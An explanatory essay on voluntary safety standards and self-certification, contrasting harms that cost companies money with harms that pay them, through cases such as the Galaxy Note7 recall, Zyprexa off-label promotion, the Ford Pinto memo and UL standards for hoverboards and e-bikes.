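# Voluntary safety standards and self-certification: what companies do about harms that cost them and harms that pay them

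## What are voluntary safety standards, self-certification and self-set policies?

Voluntary safety standards, self-certification and self-set policies are ways for companies to govern the safety of their own products and conduct, with less direct state control than under ordinary regulation. Manufacturers help write technical standards for their products, and in many markets they declare, without a government inspector present, that a product meets them. Trade associations write codes of conduct for their members. Online platforms and artificial intelligence (AI) developers publish lists of content, uses or customers they will not allow. Governments like these arrangements because they can be quick and cost the state little. The worry is that a company has weak reasons to obey a rule that loses it money, and how serious that worry is depends a good deal on the harm in question.

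In August 2016 Samsung began selling the Galaxy Note7, a phone whose lithium-ion battery could overheat and catch fire. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees recalls of household goods, listed 96 American reports of overheating, 13 of burns and 47 of property damage in *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016). The recall covered about 1.9 million phones, including replacements Samsung had issued after a first recall a month earlier. Samsung scrapped the model within two months of launch and forecast losses of more than $5 billion, according to Fortune's *Samsung Expects Another $3 Billion Hit to Profit From Note 7 Failure* (2016).

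The second case is olanzapine, a medicine that Eli Lilly sells as Zyprexa. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for psychotic disorders and later for schizophrenia and bipolar mania, but never for dementia. Lilly admitted promoting it for dementia in elderly people between 1999 and 2001, and in January 2009 agreed to plead guilty and pay $1.415 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eli Lilly and Company Agrees to Pay $1.415 Billion to Resolve Allegations*. *The effect of federal and state off-label marketing investigations on drug prescribing* (Wang, Studdert and colleagues, 2017) notes that elderly dementia patients who take drugs of this class die at a higher rate. It also puts Lilly's revenue from the drug at $4.7 billion to $5.0 billion a year between 2008 and 2010, so the federal settlement came to about three and a half months of sales. The comparison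 is rough because those sales include the approved uses, and sales are not profit.

The Note7 fires were a *harm costly to the producer*, meaning that the company that causes the harm bears most of the cost, through recalls, lawsuits or lost sales. The promotion of Zyprexa looks like a *profitable harm*, one that earns the company money or costs more to prevent than the company expects to pay for it. The definition uses the expected cost because a company that doubts it will be caught can discount even a very large fine.

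Whether a harm costs a company or pays it can also depend on the company. Battery fires cost Samsung billions. But in April 2024, after 13 US reports of overheating, including seven fires, CPSC told the public to stop using a line of e-bike batteries from Unit Pack Power, a company in Shenzhen, because it had refused to conduct an acceptable recall. In November 2025 the agency issued a similar warning about batteries from Rad Power Bikes, a Seattle importer. CPSC knew of 31 reports of fire, and Rad said it could not afford to give every customer a refund or replacement. Rad disputed that the batteries were defective and said that the recall CPSC demanded would force it to close immediately (GeekWire, 2025). Whoever is right about the defect, a nearly insolvent company cannot pay for a harm as Samsung did, and a maker overseas may expect that no American court will make it pay.

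Better detection has the opposite effect. The Zyprexa settlement came out of lawsuits by four former Lilly sales representatives. They sued under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what the government recovers. The whistleblowers in the case received about $79 million. A reward that large gives sales representatives a reason to keep evidence such as training slides.

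The settlement's effect on patients is less clear. Wang and colleagues followed new adult users of the drug at one large commercial insurer. In the states that joined the federal case, the rate of new prescriptions for unapproved uses had been falling by nearly 2% a month before the settlement, but stopped falling afterwards. They suggest that the penalties may have been too small to change the marketing, or that doctors' prescribing habits were already established. The study covers only one drug, and a commercial insurer's records probably include few of the nursing-home residents at the centre of the criminal case.

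### The terms

Scholars and officials have used "self-regulation" and related terms inconsistently, as McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin (2019) point out in *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives*, a literature review for the British government. They borrow a scale from Bartle and Vass that runs from no regulation to full statutory regulation, depending on how large a part the law and public authorities play. The scale is useful for sorting schemes, but it doesn't show which regulatory jobs a company does itself. Priest's *The Privatization of Regulation*, a Canadian study from the late 1990s, splits regulation into seven jobs: making rules, telling people about them, monitoring, enforcing, judging, imposing sanctions and evaluating the whole system. A private body can do any of these, but only the state can impose criminal punishment.

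A *voluntary standard* is a technical safety specification that industry or a standards body writes and that no law obliges a company to follow. In *self-certification*, the maker itself declares that its product meets a standard, which may be voluntary or legally binding. American carmakers, for example, certify their own cars to binding safety standards, as described below. In *third-party certification*, an organisation other than the maker or buyer tests the product and certifies it, usually for a fee that the maker pays. No accredited laboratory had certified the Unit Pack Power batteries to the relevant standard from UL, an American safety organisation that began as Underwriters Laboratories. Under *type approval*, an authority must approve a product's design before anyone may sell it.

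The remaining terms are mostly about conduct. A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise by one or more companies to meet a stated goal, with no legal penalty for breaking the promise itself. A *code of practice* is a set of conduct rules that an industry association writes and enforces on its members. One example is Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that chemical producers began in Canada and that had spread to 39 other countries by the time Priest wrote. A *self-set policy* is a rule that a single company writes for itself, interprets and can change. Priest's examples include the clothing chain Gap's guidelines on how suppliers should make its products. A *harm list* is a company's list of harms, uses or customers that it says it will prevent, refuse or watch. It is usually part of a self-set policy.

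*Active monitoring* means that the enforcer checks conduct without waiting for a complaint. Any of these arrangements can include it or lack it. Without it, the enforcer learns only what rivals, customers or employees notice and report.

### Who writes, who checks and who punishes

Three of Priest's seven jobs do most of the work in deciding whether a rule holds: writing it, checking compliance and punishing breaches.

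| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who punishes a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | Government, industry or a standards body | The maker before sale; sometimes a regulator afterwards | Regulators and courts if the rule is law or the product proves dangerous; otherwise mainly buyers |
| Third-party certification | Usually a standards body | An outside laboratory or auditor, for a fee from the maker | The certifier, by refusing or withdrawing the certificate |
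| Type approval | Government | A public authority, or a laboratory working for it, before sale | The authority, by refusing or withdrawing approval; courts |
| Code of practice | An industry association | The association, often after a complaint | The association, through fines, loss of a logo or expulsion |
| Self-set policy | The company | The company | The company |

These are typical patterns, and individual schemes vary, codes of practice most of all. Priest found that voluntary codes often carry no sanction, usually have no independent audit, and let firms that never join benefit from the reputation that members pay for. Some associations do fine their members. In Sweden, industry bodies punish misleading drug advertisements with standard fines from €4,500 for a simple offence to €15,800 for a serious one, according to *Misleading Advertising for Antidepressants in Sweden*. Fines of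 that size may not deter a drug company.

Who writes a rule tends to affect how strict it is. McEntaggart and colleagues report that studies of food and alcohol marketing in several countries found industry-written standards to be weak. But they add that a modest standard that many firms adopt may sometimes do more good than a demanding one that only a few will join. In technical fields, the only people who know enough to write the rule may be in the industry.

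Under a self-set policy, the same company writes the rule and applies it. It can interpret the rule in its own favor, or rewrite the rule just before it would become a constraint. Customers can still leave, and a court may treat a broken public promise as deceptive advertising, but nobody outside the company has the job of applying the rule. A legislature can change that. Priest describes a model she calls firm-defined regulation, in which the law requires each firm to write and enforce its own rules and the state fines firms that fail to do so. Her examples include American mine safety law.

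The state can also attach a penalty to self-certification without writing the rule. As part of the Zyprexa settlement, Lilly signed a five-year agreement with the US health department's inspector general. Certain managers had to certify every year that their departments complied, and a board committee had to certify that the compliance programme worked. A serious breach of the agreement could have excluded Lilly from Medicare and Medicaid, the federal health programmes for older and poorer Americans.

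### Drugs, cars and electronics

Of the three industries, pharmaceuticals face the strictest control before sale. In the United States, the FDA must find a drug safe and effective for the use its maker states. Doctors may then prescribe it for other purposes on their own judgement, which is known as off-label use. *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases* explains that companies generally may not market drugs for off-label uses in the United States or Europe. However, American rules let companies circulate journal articles about these uses under certain conditions.

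So a company may be allowed to supply a large market but not to advertise to it. It can also decide never to seek approval. Warner-Lambert promoted its epilepsy drug Neurontin for bipolar disorder, pain and migraine, among other conditions, and chose not to seek approval for any of them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million* (2004), the company reasoned that approval would help cheap generic copies compete with a successor drug it was planning. Because it never submitted those uses to the FDA, the agency's review could not catch problems with them.

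Self-regulation in this industry therefore covers what happens around and after approval: how companies promote drugs, what they pay doctors, and how they monitor customers such as pharmacies that order unusual quantities of opioids. The law also applies to all three, alongside the industry's codes and the companies' own systems, but prosecutors often bring cases years later.

The United States and Europe regulate cars differently. In the United States, the government writes binding safety standards, and each carmaker certifies that its vehicles meet them before selling them. The federal safety regulator tests some models after they reach the market. For exhaust emissions, however, the Environmental Protection Agency issues a certificate before sale, based largely on the maker's own test data. European countries use type approval, in which a national authority must approve the design before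 sale, based on tests by a recognised technical service. Approval in one European Union member state lets the maker sell the car in all of them. The maker picks the country and pays for the tests, so it has some influence even under type approval.

Consumer electronics have the lightest control before sale. The United States relies heavily on voluntary standards, and no federal agency has to approve the design of most electronic goods. The EU sets legal safety requirements, but makers of most consumer electronics check their own products against them, sign a declaration and apply the CE mark. The mark on these products records the maker's own statement that they comply, though shoppers may take it for official approval. Some riskier products do need an assessment by an outside body.

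These legal differences do not neatly match the two kinds of harm, those that cost companies money and those that make them money. Drug makers face the strictest checks before sale, but the profitable conduct in the Zyprexa case came after the drug was approved. Electronics makers face hardly any such checks, but a well-known brand whose phones catch fire quickly loses money.

### What would show that a company enforced its rule

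For little money, a company can publish a safety policy, run a training course, appoint an ethics officer and report how many employees work on compliance, even if it never intends to give up a sale for safety. Better evidence of commitment is a decision in which the company gave something up to follow its policy. The clearest examples are refusing a sale, withdrawing a product, dropping a customer or delaying a launch, and losing revenue or market position as a result.

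The cost has to be judged against the business at stake. Dropping one small customer proves little if the company keeps its largest customer, which breaks the same rule. If a company withdraws a product only after a regulator or court forces it to, the credit belongs to the regulator or court. Likewise, Lilly's $1.415 billion payment is no evidence that its own controls worked, since prosecutors and former employees brought it about.

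Samsung's withdrawal of the Note7 meets the test on cost, but it is fairly weak evidence that the company would keep a rule against its interests, because selling phones that were catching fire would probably have cost it more. Costly enforcement is most informative when the harm is profitable and the company could have kept the money by not enforcing its rule.

A code that has never led to an expulsion might be so effective that nobody breaks it, or so lax that nobody checks. Responsible Care was closer to the second, at least in its early years. Every member of the Canadian chemical producers' association had to follow the programme, and Priest notes that participating companies had been prosecuted for environmental violations, yet none had lost its membership. One company had left the association to escape the programme's requirements, which suggests that they were a burden, but also shows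 how easily a firm can avoid a voluntary rule. Active monitoring helps to separate the two explanations, because finding few breaches after looking for them is better evidence of compliance than receiving few complaints.

Outsiders rarely see a company's most important safety decisions, because companies seldom announce the sales they refuse and a launch delayed for safety reasons can look like any other delay. Much of the detailed evidence comes from lawsuits, whistleblowers and regulators' files, which record failures far more often than successes. The lack of a public example of a company enforcing its policy at its own expense is therefore weaker evidence against it than a document showing that its staff saw a breach and let the sale go through.

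## When does it pay a company to prevent a harm?

For a company that cares only about money, preventing a harm is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c + g

It pays a company to prevent a harm when p × L × d > c + g. Here p is the chance that someone traces the harm to the company, and L is what the company then pays in recalls, damages, fines and lost sales. The discount factor d reflects that a payment due in ten years costs the company less than the same payment today. It is 1 for immediate payment and shrinks towards 0 the longer the company can wait. On the right side, c is the cost of preventing the harm and g is the profit the company gives up by doing so. The harm is costly to the company if the left side is larger and profitable if the right side is larger.

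How the cost of prevention (c) compares with the profit lost by preventing the harm (g) varies a lot between industries. A safer battery may add to the cost of each phone, but the phone still sells, so g is small. A drug company that stops promoting a medicine for an unapproved use spends almost nothing on prevention, but it loses the profit on every prescription the promotion would have brought in.

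American courts use a similar calculation to judge negligence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is at fault for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the chance of an accident multiplied by the resulting loss. Hand counted everyone's losses, while a company deciding for itself counts only what it expects to pay. A company can therefore save money by skipping a precaution that Hand's test would require if victims cannot tell who hurt them, cannot sue, or settle for little.

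### An invented example

Suppose a company sells a million electric heaters a year, a few of which will set houses on fire. A better switch would cost $2 per heater, or $2 million in all. It would also make the heaters slightly less convenient, which would lose the company $1 million of profit to rivals, so c + g is $3 million. If investigators trace the fires to the heater, the company will pay $10 million. It discounts future money at 10% a year.

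| Situation | p | d | p × d × L | c + g | Does prevention pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators probably trace the fires; the company pays after one year | 0.6 | 0.91 | $5.5 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Investigators probably miss the cause; the company pays after one year | 0.2 | 0.91 | $1.8 million | $3 million | No |
| Investigators probably trace the fires; the company pays after ten years | 0.6 | 0.39 | $2.3 million | $3 million | No |

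The heater is equally dangerous in every row. In the second row p is low, perhaps because the fire usually destroys the evidence along with the heater. If payment comes after one year, the company stops fitting the better switch once p drops below about a third. If p is 0.6, it stops once the delay before payment reaches a little over seven years. That seven-year limit assumes a discount rate of 10% a year. At 5%, the company would still fit the switch even if it expected to pay after ten years.

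A penalty has to be much larger to make up for poor detection or delay. If p is 0.2 and payment comes ten years later, L has to reach nearly $39 million before the company fits a $3 million switch.

At a 10% discount rate, a company deciding in 2000 would have valued Lilly's 2009 Zyprexa settlement at about $600 million, and at less if it allowed for the chance that nobody would find out. Its managers may also have expected to be in other jobs by the time the company had to pay.

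The inequality leaves out conscience, and some managers will spend money on safety that they never expect to recover. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, expects this to be rare among companies with outside shareholders, who can replace such managers, and in competitive markets, where cheaper rivals can undercut the company. He acknowledges that the owners of a private firm may choose to accept lower returns. The inequality also treats p and L as known, but a company may have only a vague idea of either. A company that underestimates them will sometimes cause a harm that ruins it.

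### The Ford fuel-leak memo

A 1973 Ford memorandum on fuel leaks is the best-known example of a company putting a price on its customers' lives, though people somewhat misunderstand it. In it, Ford employees Grush and Saunby compared the cost of a part that would reduce fuel leaks with the value of the deaths, injuries and damage it would prevent. The magazine Mother Jones reprinted their figures in *11 vs burn death* (1977).

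| | Number | Dollars each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| Vehicles to modify | 12.5 million | $11 | **About $137 million** |

By these figures, the part cost almost three times as much as it was worth. It would have broken even at about $4 per vehicle, or at $11 if Grush and Saunby had valued each death at roughly $690,000.

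In *Pinto Madness* (Mother Jones, 1977), the journalist Mark Dowie linked the analysis to the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank sat behind the rear axle and could rupture in a rear-end collision. He wrote that Ford had waited eight years to fix the car because, by its own analysis, "it wasn't profitable to make the changes sooner". On this reading, Ford had done the private calculation above and found that compensating burned customers would cost less than fitting an $11 part.

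Gary Schwartz, a law professor, disputed this reading in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The memo was about fuel leaking from cars that roll over, but the Pinto was notorious for rear-end collisions. Ford wrote it for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, as part of its case against a proposed rule. The $200,000 was based on the regulator's own estimate of what a traffic death costs society, not on what Ford expected to pay in lawsuits. The 12.5 million vehicles were every manufacturer's cars and light trucks, not just Ford's. By 1973, the Pinto had already been on sale for more than two years. The memo was therefore an argument about what the law should require, and its calculation is closer to Hand's sum than to a company's private one.

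The difference matters because Ford's own costs could have been higher or lower than the social cost. In 1978 a California jury awarded Richard Grimshaw, a 13-year-old severely burned when a car rear-ended the Pinto he was riding in, about $3 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. The Pinto's driver, Lily Gray, died. Even after the cut, Ford owed more than $6 million for one death and one serious burn, which would have come to $267,000 at the memo's values. But few victims win a jury award. If fewer than about one in 25 had won as much and the rest nothing, Ford's expected bill would have been below the social cost in its own memo.

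Schwartz also disputed the car's reputation. Danley's *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) repeats figures that Schwartz took from a trial exhibit. Each year, the Pinto was involved in 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million cars on the road, compared with 7.3 for compact and subcompact cars and 6.8 for all vehicles. A Ford analysis of deaths in rear-end crashes with fire between 1975 and 1980 found a rate about a fifth higher for the Pinto than for other small cars. Schwartz distrusted that comparison because the other cars included the Volkswagen Beetle, which has its engine at the back and its fuel tank at the front, and because some later Pintos had a modified fuel system. The Pinto was probably typical of small cars overall but somewhat worse than most in rear-end crashes with fire.

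Cost may still have influenced where Ford placed the Pinto's tank. Crash tests had shown fuel leaks at fairly low speeds, and Ford tested several modifications but kept a conventional tank in the conventional place. Historians of the case attribute that choice partly to engineers' distrust of unproven designs. The memo can't show whether cost also played a part, because it was about a different problem.

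### When one company's accident hurts its rivals

In the inequality, L falls on the company that caused the harm, but in practice its competitors can lose money too. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Union Carbide lost money, and Lenox notes that the shares of other chemical companies also fell.

He traces this to what outsiders can observe. If customers and campaigners can tell which companies are safe, they can punish the dangerous ones and reward the rest, which gives each company its own reason to improve. But safety is hard to see from outside, and a company that publishes detailed data on its own performance may only give its critics evidence to use against it, since its rivals have published nothing to compare it with. So the public may blame a whole industry for what a few companies did, or target the best-known company.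 King, Lenox and Barnett call the result a "reputation commons", by analogy with a shared pasture that each farmer is tempted to overgraze.

Suppose an accident would cost the company responsible $40 million and its nine rivals $60 million in total, and preventing it would cost $50 million. (These figures are invented.) The company won't prevent it, since it would spend $50 million to save $40 million. Prevention would save the ten companies together $100 million, so the nine rivals have a good reason to make the tenth prevent the accident. But any rival that polices the company would pay the full cost of doing so and get only a share of the benefit, so each would prefer to let another do it.

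Small communities have solved this problem by punishing cheats. Lenox mentions New England lobster fishers who cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfished, and medieval Maghribi traders in the Mediterranean who refused to deal with merchants who broke their code. Modern companies can't do much of this. Destroying a rival's property is a crime, and competition law restricts collective boycotts and makes even fines legally risky for a trade association. A company can also leave the association to avoid punishment.

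Voluntary programmes can survive some free-riding. Lenox cites a model by Segerson and Dawson in which some companies join as long as membership costs less than the regulation or protests they would otherwise face. The companies that join tend to have the most to lose if the programme collapses, and the rest of the industry benefits without joining. In the American chemical industry, the non-members were mostly small companies or ones that made few chemicals.

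Membership can also weaken a company's own reasons to be careful. A company that follows its industry's standard practices can use that in court to argue that it wasn't negligent, even if its record is worse than average, and this lowers L. Unless somebody checks what members do, a code that the industry wrote to protect its reputation can make carelessness cheaper. Field evidence on Responsible Care gives some support to this worry.

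### Heading off a stricter law

A company may also adopt a modest voluntary rule to make a costly law less likely. The rule can pay for itself this way even when nobody would have sued over the harm. If a law would cost an industry $500 million and a voluntary programme would cut the chance of that law by 20 percentage points, the programme is worth $100 million to the industry, even if it prevents no injuries. Its value depends on whether legislators and voters think the industry has dealt with the problem.

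Malhotra (2019), a political economist at Stanford, gives the example of Juul, which makes nicotine vaping devices. The company restricted shop sales of the sweet and fruity flavours that appeal to children. Malhotra reads this as an attempt to prevent a ban on all shop sales, or on all flavours, including mint and menthol.

Forestalling a law isn't always bad for the public. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett argue this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), using a model in which firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise and demand a law, which takes time and money. If they do, both sides lobby and a binding rule results. Firms can work out how large a voluntary cut would convince consumers that a campaign wasn't worth the trouble. They make that cut if it costs them less than fighting over the law and then obeying it.

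In an invented example, a strict law would be worth $100 million to the people who live near a group of factories, but campaigning for it would cost them $30 million, leaving them $70 million ahead. The law and the lobbying against it would cost the factories $90 million. If the factories instead offer a voluntary programme that is worth $71 million to the residents and costs $50 million to run, the residents are $1 million better off than if they had campaigned, and the factories save $40 million. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett give conditions under which voluntary action, when it happens, leaves both sides better off once political costs are counted.

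But residents compare the programme with a political campaign, which is expensive for some people. If the residents were scattered and poor, and a campaign would cost them $90 million, the factories could prevent one with a programme worth only $11 million. The residents would do slightly better than by campaigning, but they would get about a ninth of what the law would have given them. If a campaign cost more than $100 million, they would never start one, and the factories would have no reason to offer anything.

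The good result also depends on the voluntary cut lasting. A chimney filter is expensive to install and stays in place once it is paid for, but a company can quickly rewrite a policy it set itself after the bill has failed. The residents also have to know how much good the programme does, or the factories can satisfy them with a much weaker one.

### What the public notices

Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this last condition in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), which reports experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked people how strongly they supported strict environmental rules, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary programme and asked again.

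The programmes varied in how much companies promised, such as making containers from 70% or 30% recycled material in the packaging example, and in whether all the companies in the industry joined or only half. Fairly modest programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when every company joined.

Malhotra also simulated the political result. Without any voluntary programme, supporters of regulation won in 68% of cases. That fell to 4% when every company joined a demanding programme and to 16% when every company joined a weak one. Even demanding programmes made little difference if they covered only part of an industry. He concludes that greenwashing may work if a whole industry takes part, and that outside auditors may need to check what companies do and tell the public.

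These results come from survey answers and simulations built on them, so they show what people say they want just after reading about a company's promise. In a real campaign, opponents would point out that 30% recycled content is a weak promise. Asking people the same question twice may also lead some of them to change their answer. But even the officials and activists in the experiments, who might have been expected to look harder at the details, became somewhat less supportive of regulation.

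The results also suggest a reason why industry codes are often weak. If a programme needs nearly every company to join in order to prevent legislation, the least willing company has a lot of bargaining power, and the others may lower the standard until it agrees. This would fit the weak industry-written rules on food and alcohol marketing that McEntaggart and colleagues found. A broad, modest standard can be better than none, but it can also take the place of a stronger law. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* similarly sums up the wider debate by saying that crowding out public regulation may save money, but that the gains may be smaller than those from a government rule and depend on companies making a genuine effort.

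### The case for letting companies write the rules

Companies have advantages as rule-makers, mostly because they can prevent harms at lower cost. The engineers who design a product usually know best which part fails and what it would cost to replace, and a regulator often has to ask them. In the Ford memo, the regulator supplied the value of a life and Ford supplied the $11 cost of the fix. This knowledge helps a company write a sensible rule when the harm is costly to it. But a company that doesn't want the rule can use the same knowledge to overstate the cost of a fix, and the regulator may have little to check the figure against.

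Companies can also move faster than governments. In January 1969 NHTSA proposed a rear-impact test for fuel tanks, in which a moving barrier would hit the car at 20 miles an hour. In August 1970 it proposed a tougher version with a fixed barrier. No rear-impact test became binding until the 1977 models. Ford decided to make all its cars meet the original, weaker test by 1973, so its customers got some protection about four years before the law required any. But Ford also opposed the tougher test during those years, and meeting the weaker one early may well have been part of the same strategy.

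Self-regulation is often cheaper too, partly because the state needs fewer inspectors and officials. The American chemical industry's trade association claimed that voluntary action could cut pollution at a lower cost to companies and society than regulation, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) uses a formal model and finds a more mixed result, in which the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. In the model, when no regulator is active, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end boycotts, which benefits the activists and hurts the companies. If a harm injures people every year, the injuries during a long delay can easily outweigh the savings on officials.

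Finally, private rules can cross borders more easily than laws. Lenox lists shipping rules in the international maritime industry among the successful cases of self-regulation, and ships spend much of their time where no single government is in charge. A big buyer can also put safety terms in its contracts with factories abroad, as Gap did with its guidelines for suppliers. A factory owner who doesn't fear American courts may still fear losing an American customer, who can act within weeks. In the inequality, the buyer raises L for the factory and removes most of the delay. It raises p only if it inspects the factory, and the threat works only if the buyer is willing to drop a cheap supplier over what it finds.

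## Did voluntary standards stop electronics from catching fire?

For more than a century, American insurers and shops have given factories a reason to make electrical products safer by refusing unsafe ones. In 1894 William Henry Merrill, an engineer in Chicago, set up a laboratory to test electrical materials for fire insurers, which later became UL. Insurers wanted the tests because they paid for fire damage, and shops want them because a customer whose house burns down can sue the shop, which may be the only business the customer can realistically sue if the factory is abroad.

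Safety marks have probably prevented many fires in toasters and lamps, though prevented fires can't be counted. The record for lithium-ion batteries is worse. The Galaxy Note7's batteries passed their certification tests, but some caught fire. Hoverboards went on sale before there was a safety standard for them, and most e-bikes in American shops had no indication that they met the e-bike standard.

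### How a product gets a UL mark

A committee writes each UL standard. Its members come from manufacturers, testing laboratories, regulators, retailers and consumer groups, and its rules stop any one group from dominating. Members propose changes, comment on them and vote, and a change normally needs two-thirds of the votes cast.

CPSC engineers take part in standards committees but can't make them act. In January 2024 they wrote to the committee for hoverboards and scooters about continuing fires, and it issued a new edition of its standard three months later. The e-bike committee reviewed numerous proposals for extra requirements in December 2021 but had still not voted on them when CPSC drafted its own binding rule, according to the text of that proposal, *Safety Standard for Lithium-Ion Batteries Used in Micromobility Products* (2026).

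A maker that wants the mark sends samples to a laboratory for testing. For an e-bike, engineers test the battery, charger and control electronics together. They shake the battery pack on a vibrating table, check that burning plastic parts go out within a set time, and force the battery and motor outside their safe limits. If the samples pass, inspectors visit the factory unannounced during the year to check that it still makes the same product. The maker pays for the tests and the visits. It also chooses the laboratory, which gives the laboratory some reason to be lenient, as research on auditors in other industries has found.

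A non-profit, UL Standards & Engagement, publishes UL's standards, and a company, UL Solutions, sells the tests in competition with firms such as Intertek and TÜV Rheinland. The non-profit was the company's main owner when UL Solutions listed its shares in 2024, so the non-profit gains when more products need testing.

### Why the regulator has to try the voluntary standard first

CPSC can write binding safety rules, but since 1981 the Consumer Product Safety Act has limited when it may do so. The agency must rely on a voluntary standard if following it would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and products are likely to be in substantial compliance with it. To issue a rule, the commissioners must find that the voluntary standard fails one of these tests, that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that no less burdensome rule would adequately reduce the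 risk. The Act gives no percentage for "substantial" compliance.

Relying on voluntary standards makes sense when the harm is costly to the producer, because most makers will follow a good standard to protect themselves and a federal rule would mostly add paperwork. It works badly when makers save money by ignoring the standard, because the regulator has to document the failure before it can act, and much of the evidence comes from fires that have already happened.

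CPSC can act more quickly by seeking a recall of a particular dangerous product, which doesn't require writing a rule. It did this for both the Note7 and the hoverboards.

### The phone that passed

CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade association, runs a certification scheme for phone batteries, which are tested in laboratories it approves. The big US phone networks require this certification for the phones they sell. In October 2016 the Wall Street Journal reported that Samsung had certified the Note7's batteries in its own CTIA-approved laboratory, and that no other phone maker did this. Samsung said its laboratory had found no problem in the original phones or the replacements. The scheme looked like third-party certification, but Samsung's use of it was closer to self-certification.

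Samsung bought the batteries from its affiliate Samsung SDI and from Amperex Technology, a Hong Kong company. When phones began to burn in August, Samsung blamed the SDI batteries. It stopped sales on 2 September and started replacing the phones with ones that contained Amperex batteries, almost two weeks before it agreed a formal recall with CPSC. The replacements caught fire too. On 5 October one filled a Southwest Airlines plane with smoke at the gate in Louisville, Kentucky, and within a week Samsung had ended production.

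Samsung explained the fires in January 2017, with findings from UL, TÜV Rheinland and the engineering consultancy Exponent. The pouch around the SDI battery left too little room at one upper corner, so the electrodes bent there and the positive and negative layers could touch and short-circuit. The Amperex battery had a different fault. Welding had left sharp burrs on a metal tab that could pierce the insulation between the layers. Some of the batteries also lacked a piece of protective tape.

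A phone's electronics can cut off an overcharging battery but can do little about a short circuit inside the cell. CPSC made the same point about e-bikes in its 2026 proposal.

An independent laboratory probably would not have caught either fault by testing a handful of samples. CPSC had 96 reports of overheating among 1.9 million recalled phones, or about one in 20,000. At that rate, a laboratory that tests 100 phones has about a 0.5% chance of seeing the fault. The share of defective batteries must have been higher, since customers had used the phones for only a few weeks. A good laboratory also stresses its samples harder than customers do. But Samsung's own investigation used some 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries, far more than any certification scheme tests.

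After the Galaxy Note 7 fires, Samsung adopted an eight-step check that included X-raying batteries, taking some of them apart and repeatedly charging large numbers of finished phones. These steps can catch production mistakes that a test of the design can easily miss. Elliot Kaye, chairman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission, called for an update of the industry's voluntary standard. Samsung faced losses of more than $5 billion, which gave it enough reason to change its testing without a law.

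### Hoverboards

Hoverboards, two-wheeled boards that riders steer by leaning, reached American homes in large numbers in late 2015. Many small Chinese factories made near-identical boards that importers sold under dozens of names, so buyers often did not know who had made theirs. CPSC staff who examined boards involved in fires found poor cells, bad workmanship and electronics that did too little to limit the temperature.

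Retailers acted first. In December 2015 Amazon asked hoverboard sellers to prove that their boards met existing battery and charger standards, and it took some boards off sale. UL wrote a test for the whole electrical system, UL 2272, and began accepting boards for testing early in 2016, although the full consensus standard did not come out until November. On 18 February CPSC warned manufacturers, importers and retailers that boards that did not meet UL 2272 posed an unreasonable risk of fire, and that it might stop them at the ports or seek recalls. It had counted 52 fires in 24 states in eleven weeks. In July ten companies recalled about 501,000 boards.

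UL 2272 was still a voluntary standard, but after the letter, an importer who ignored it could lose a whole shipment within weeks. This strengthened the incentive to comply, because a financial loss became more likely and would come much sooner.

The effect seems to have lasted. In 2023 a survey of physical shops for CPSC found a laboratory's mark on 17 of 19 battery-powered devices other than e-bikes. That sample is tiny, and it probably overstates how common the marks are, since roughly 80% of hoverboards, electric skateboards and similar devices are sold online.

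Fires still occurred. Between 2019 and 2023, CPSC identified 39 deaths from battery fires in small electric vehicles, of which 12 involved e-bikes, 13 involved e-scooters, and 14 involved hoverboards or other types. Manufacturers make more than a million hoverboards a year, so the risk per board may be low. Some of the boards that burned may have predated the standard or come from sellers who ignored it. But certification did not bring the number of deaths close to zero.

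### E-bikes

An e-bike's battery pack contains many lithium-ion cells. If one cell gets too hot, chemical reactions inside it produce more heat, a process called thermal runaway. The liquid in the cell ignites, and the heat can set off the cells next to it. A good pack has a battery management system, a circuit that disconnects the cells when their voltage, current or temperature goes outside the safe range. Just over half of the 227 incidents CPSC identified began while the device was charging, often inside a home.

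UL published a standard for the battery packs, UL 2271, in 2013 and one for the e-bike's whole electrical system, UL 2849, in 2020. But the 2023 survey found a laboratory's mark on only 10 of 93 e-bikes in physical shops. The owners of these shops have the most to fear from a lawsuit, so the threat of liability had not been enough to make them insist on certification.

Some of the unmarked bikes may have passed other tests, since some brands use European standards (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *Industry now can comment on CPSC proposed e-mobility device, battery testing standards*, 2026). CPSC considers the European e-bike standard weaker, partly because it has no equivalent of UL's flammability tests.

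Cost is probably much of the explanation. CPSC staff put the cost of compliance at $230 per e-bike, against about $115 per e-scooter. A company that sells 10,000 bikes a year can save $2.3 million by using cheaper batteries, and a small importer or overseas factory may never pay for a building its batteries burn down. Customers don't correct this either, because neighbours in an apartment block bear part of the risk without having chosen the bike, and the riders most exposed are often poor. Consumer Reports found that delivery workers may be unable to afford certified devices, and New York Daily News (2025) reported that many of them buy knockoff spare batteries to keep working through the day.

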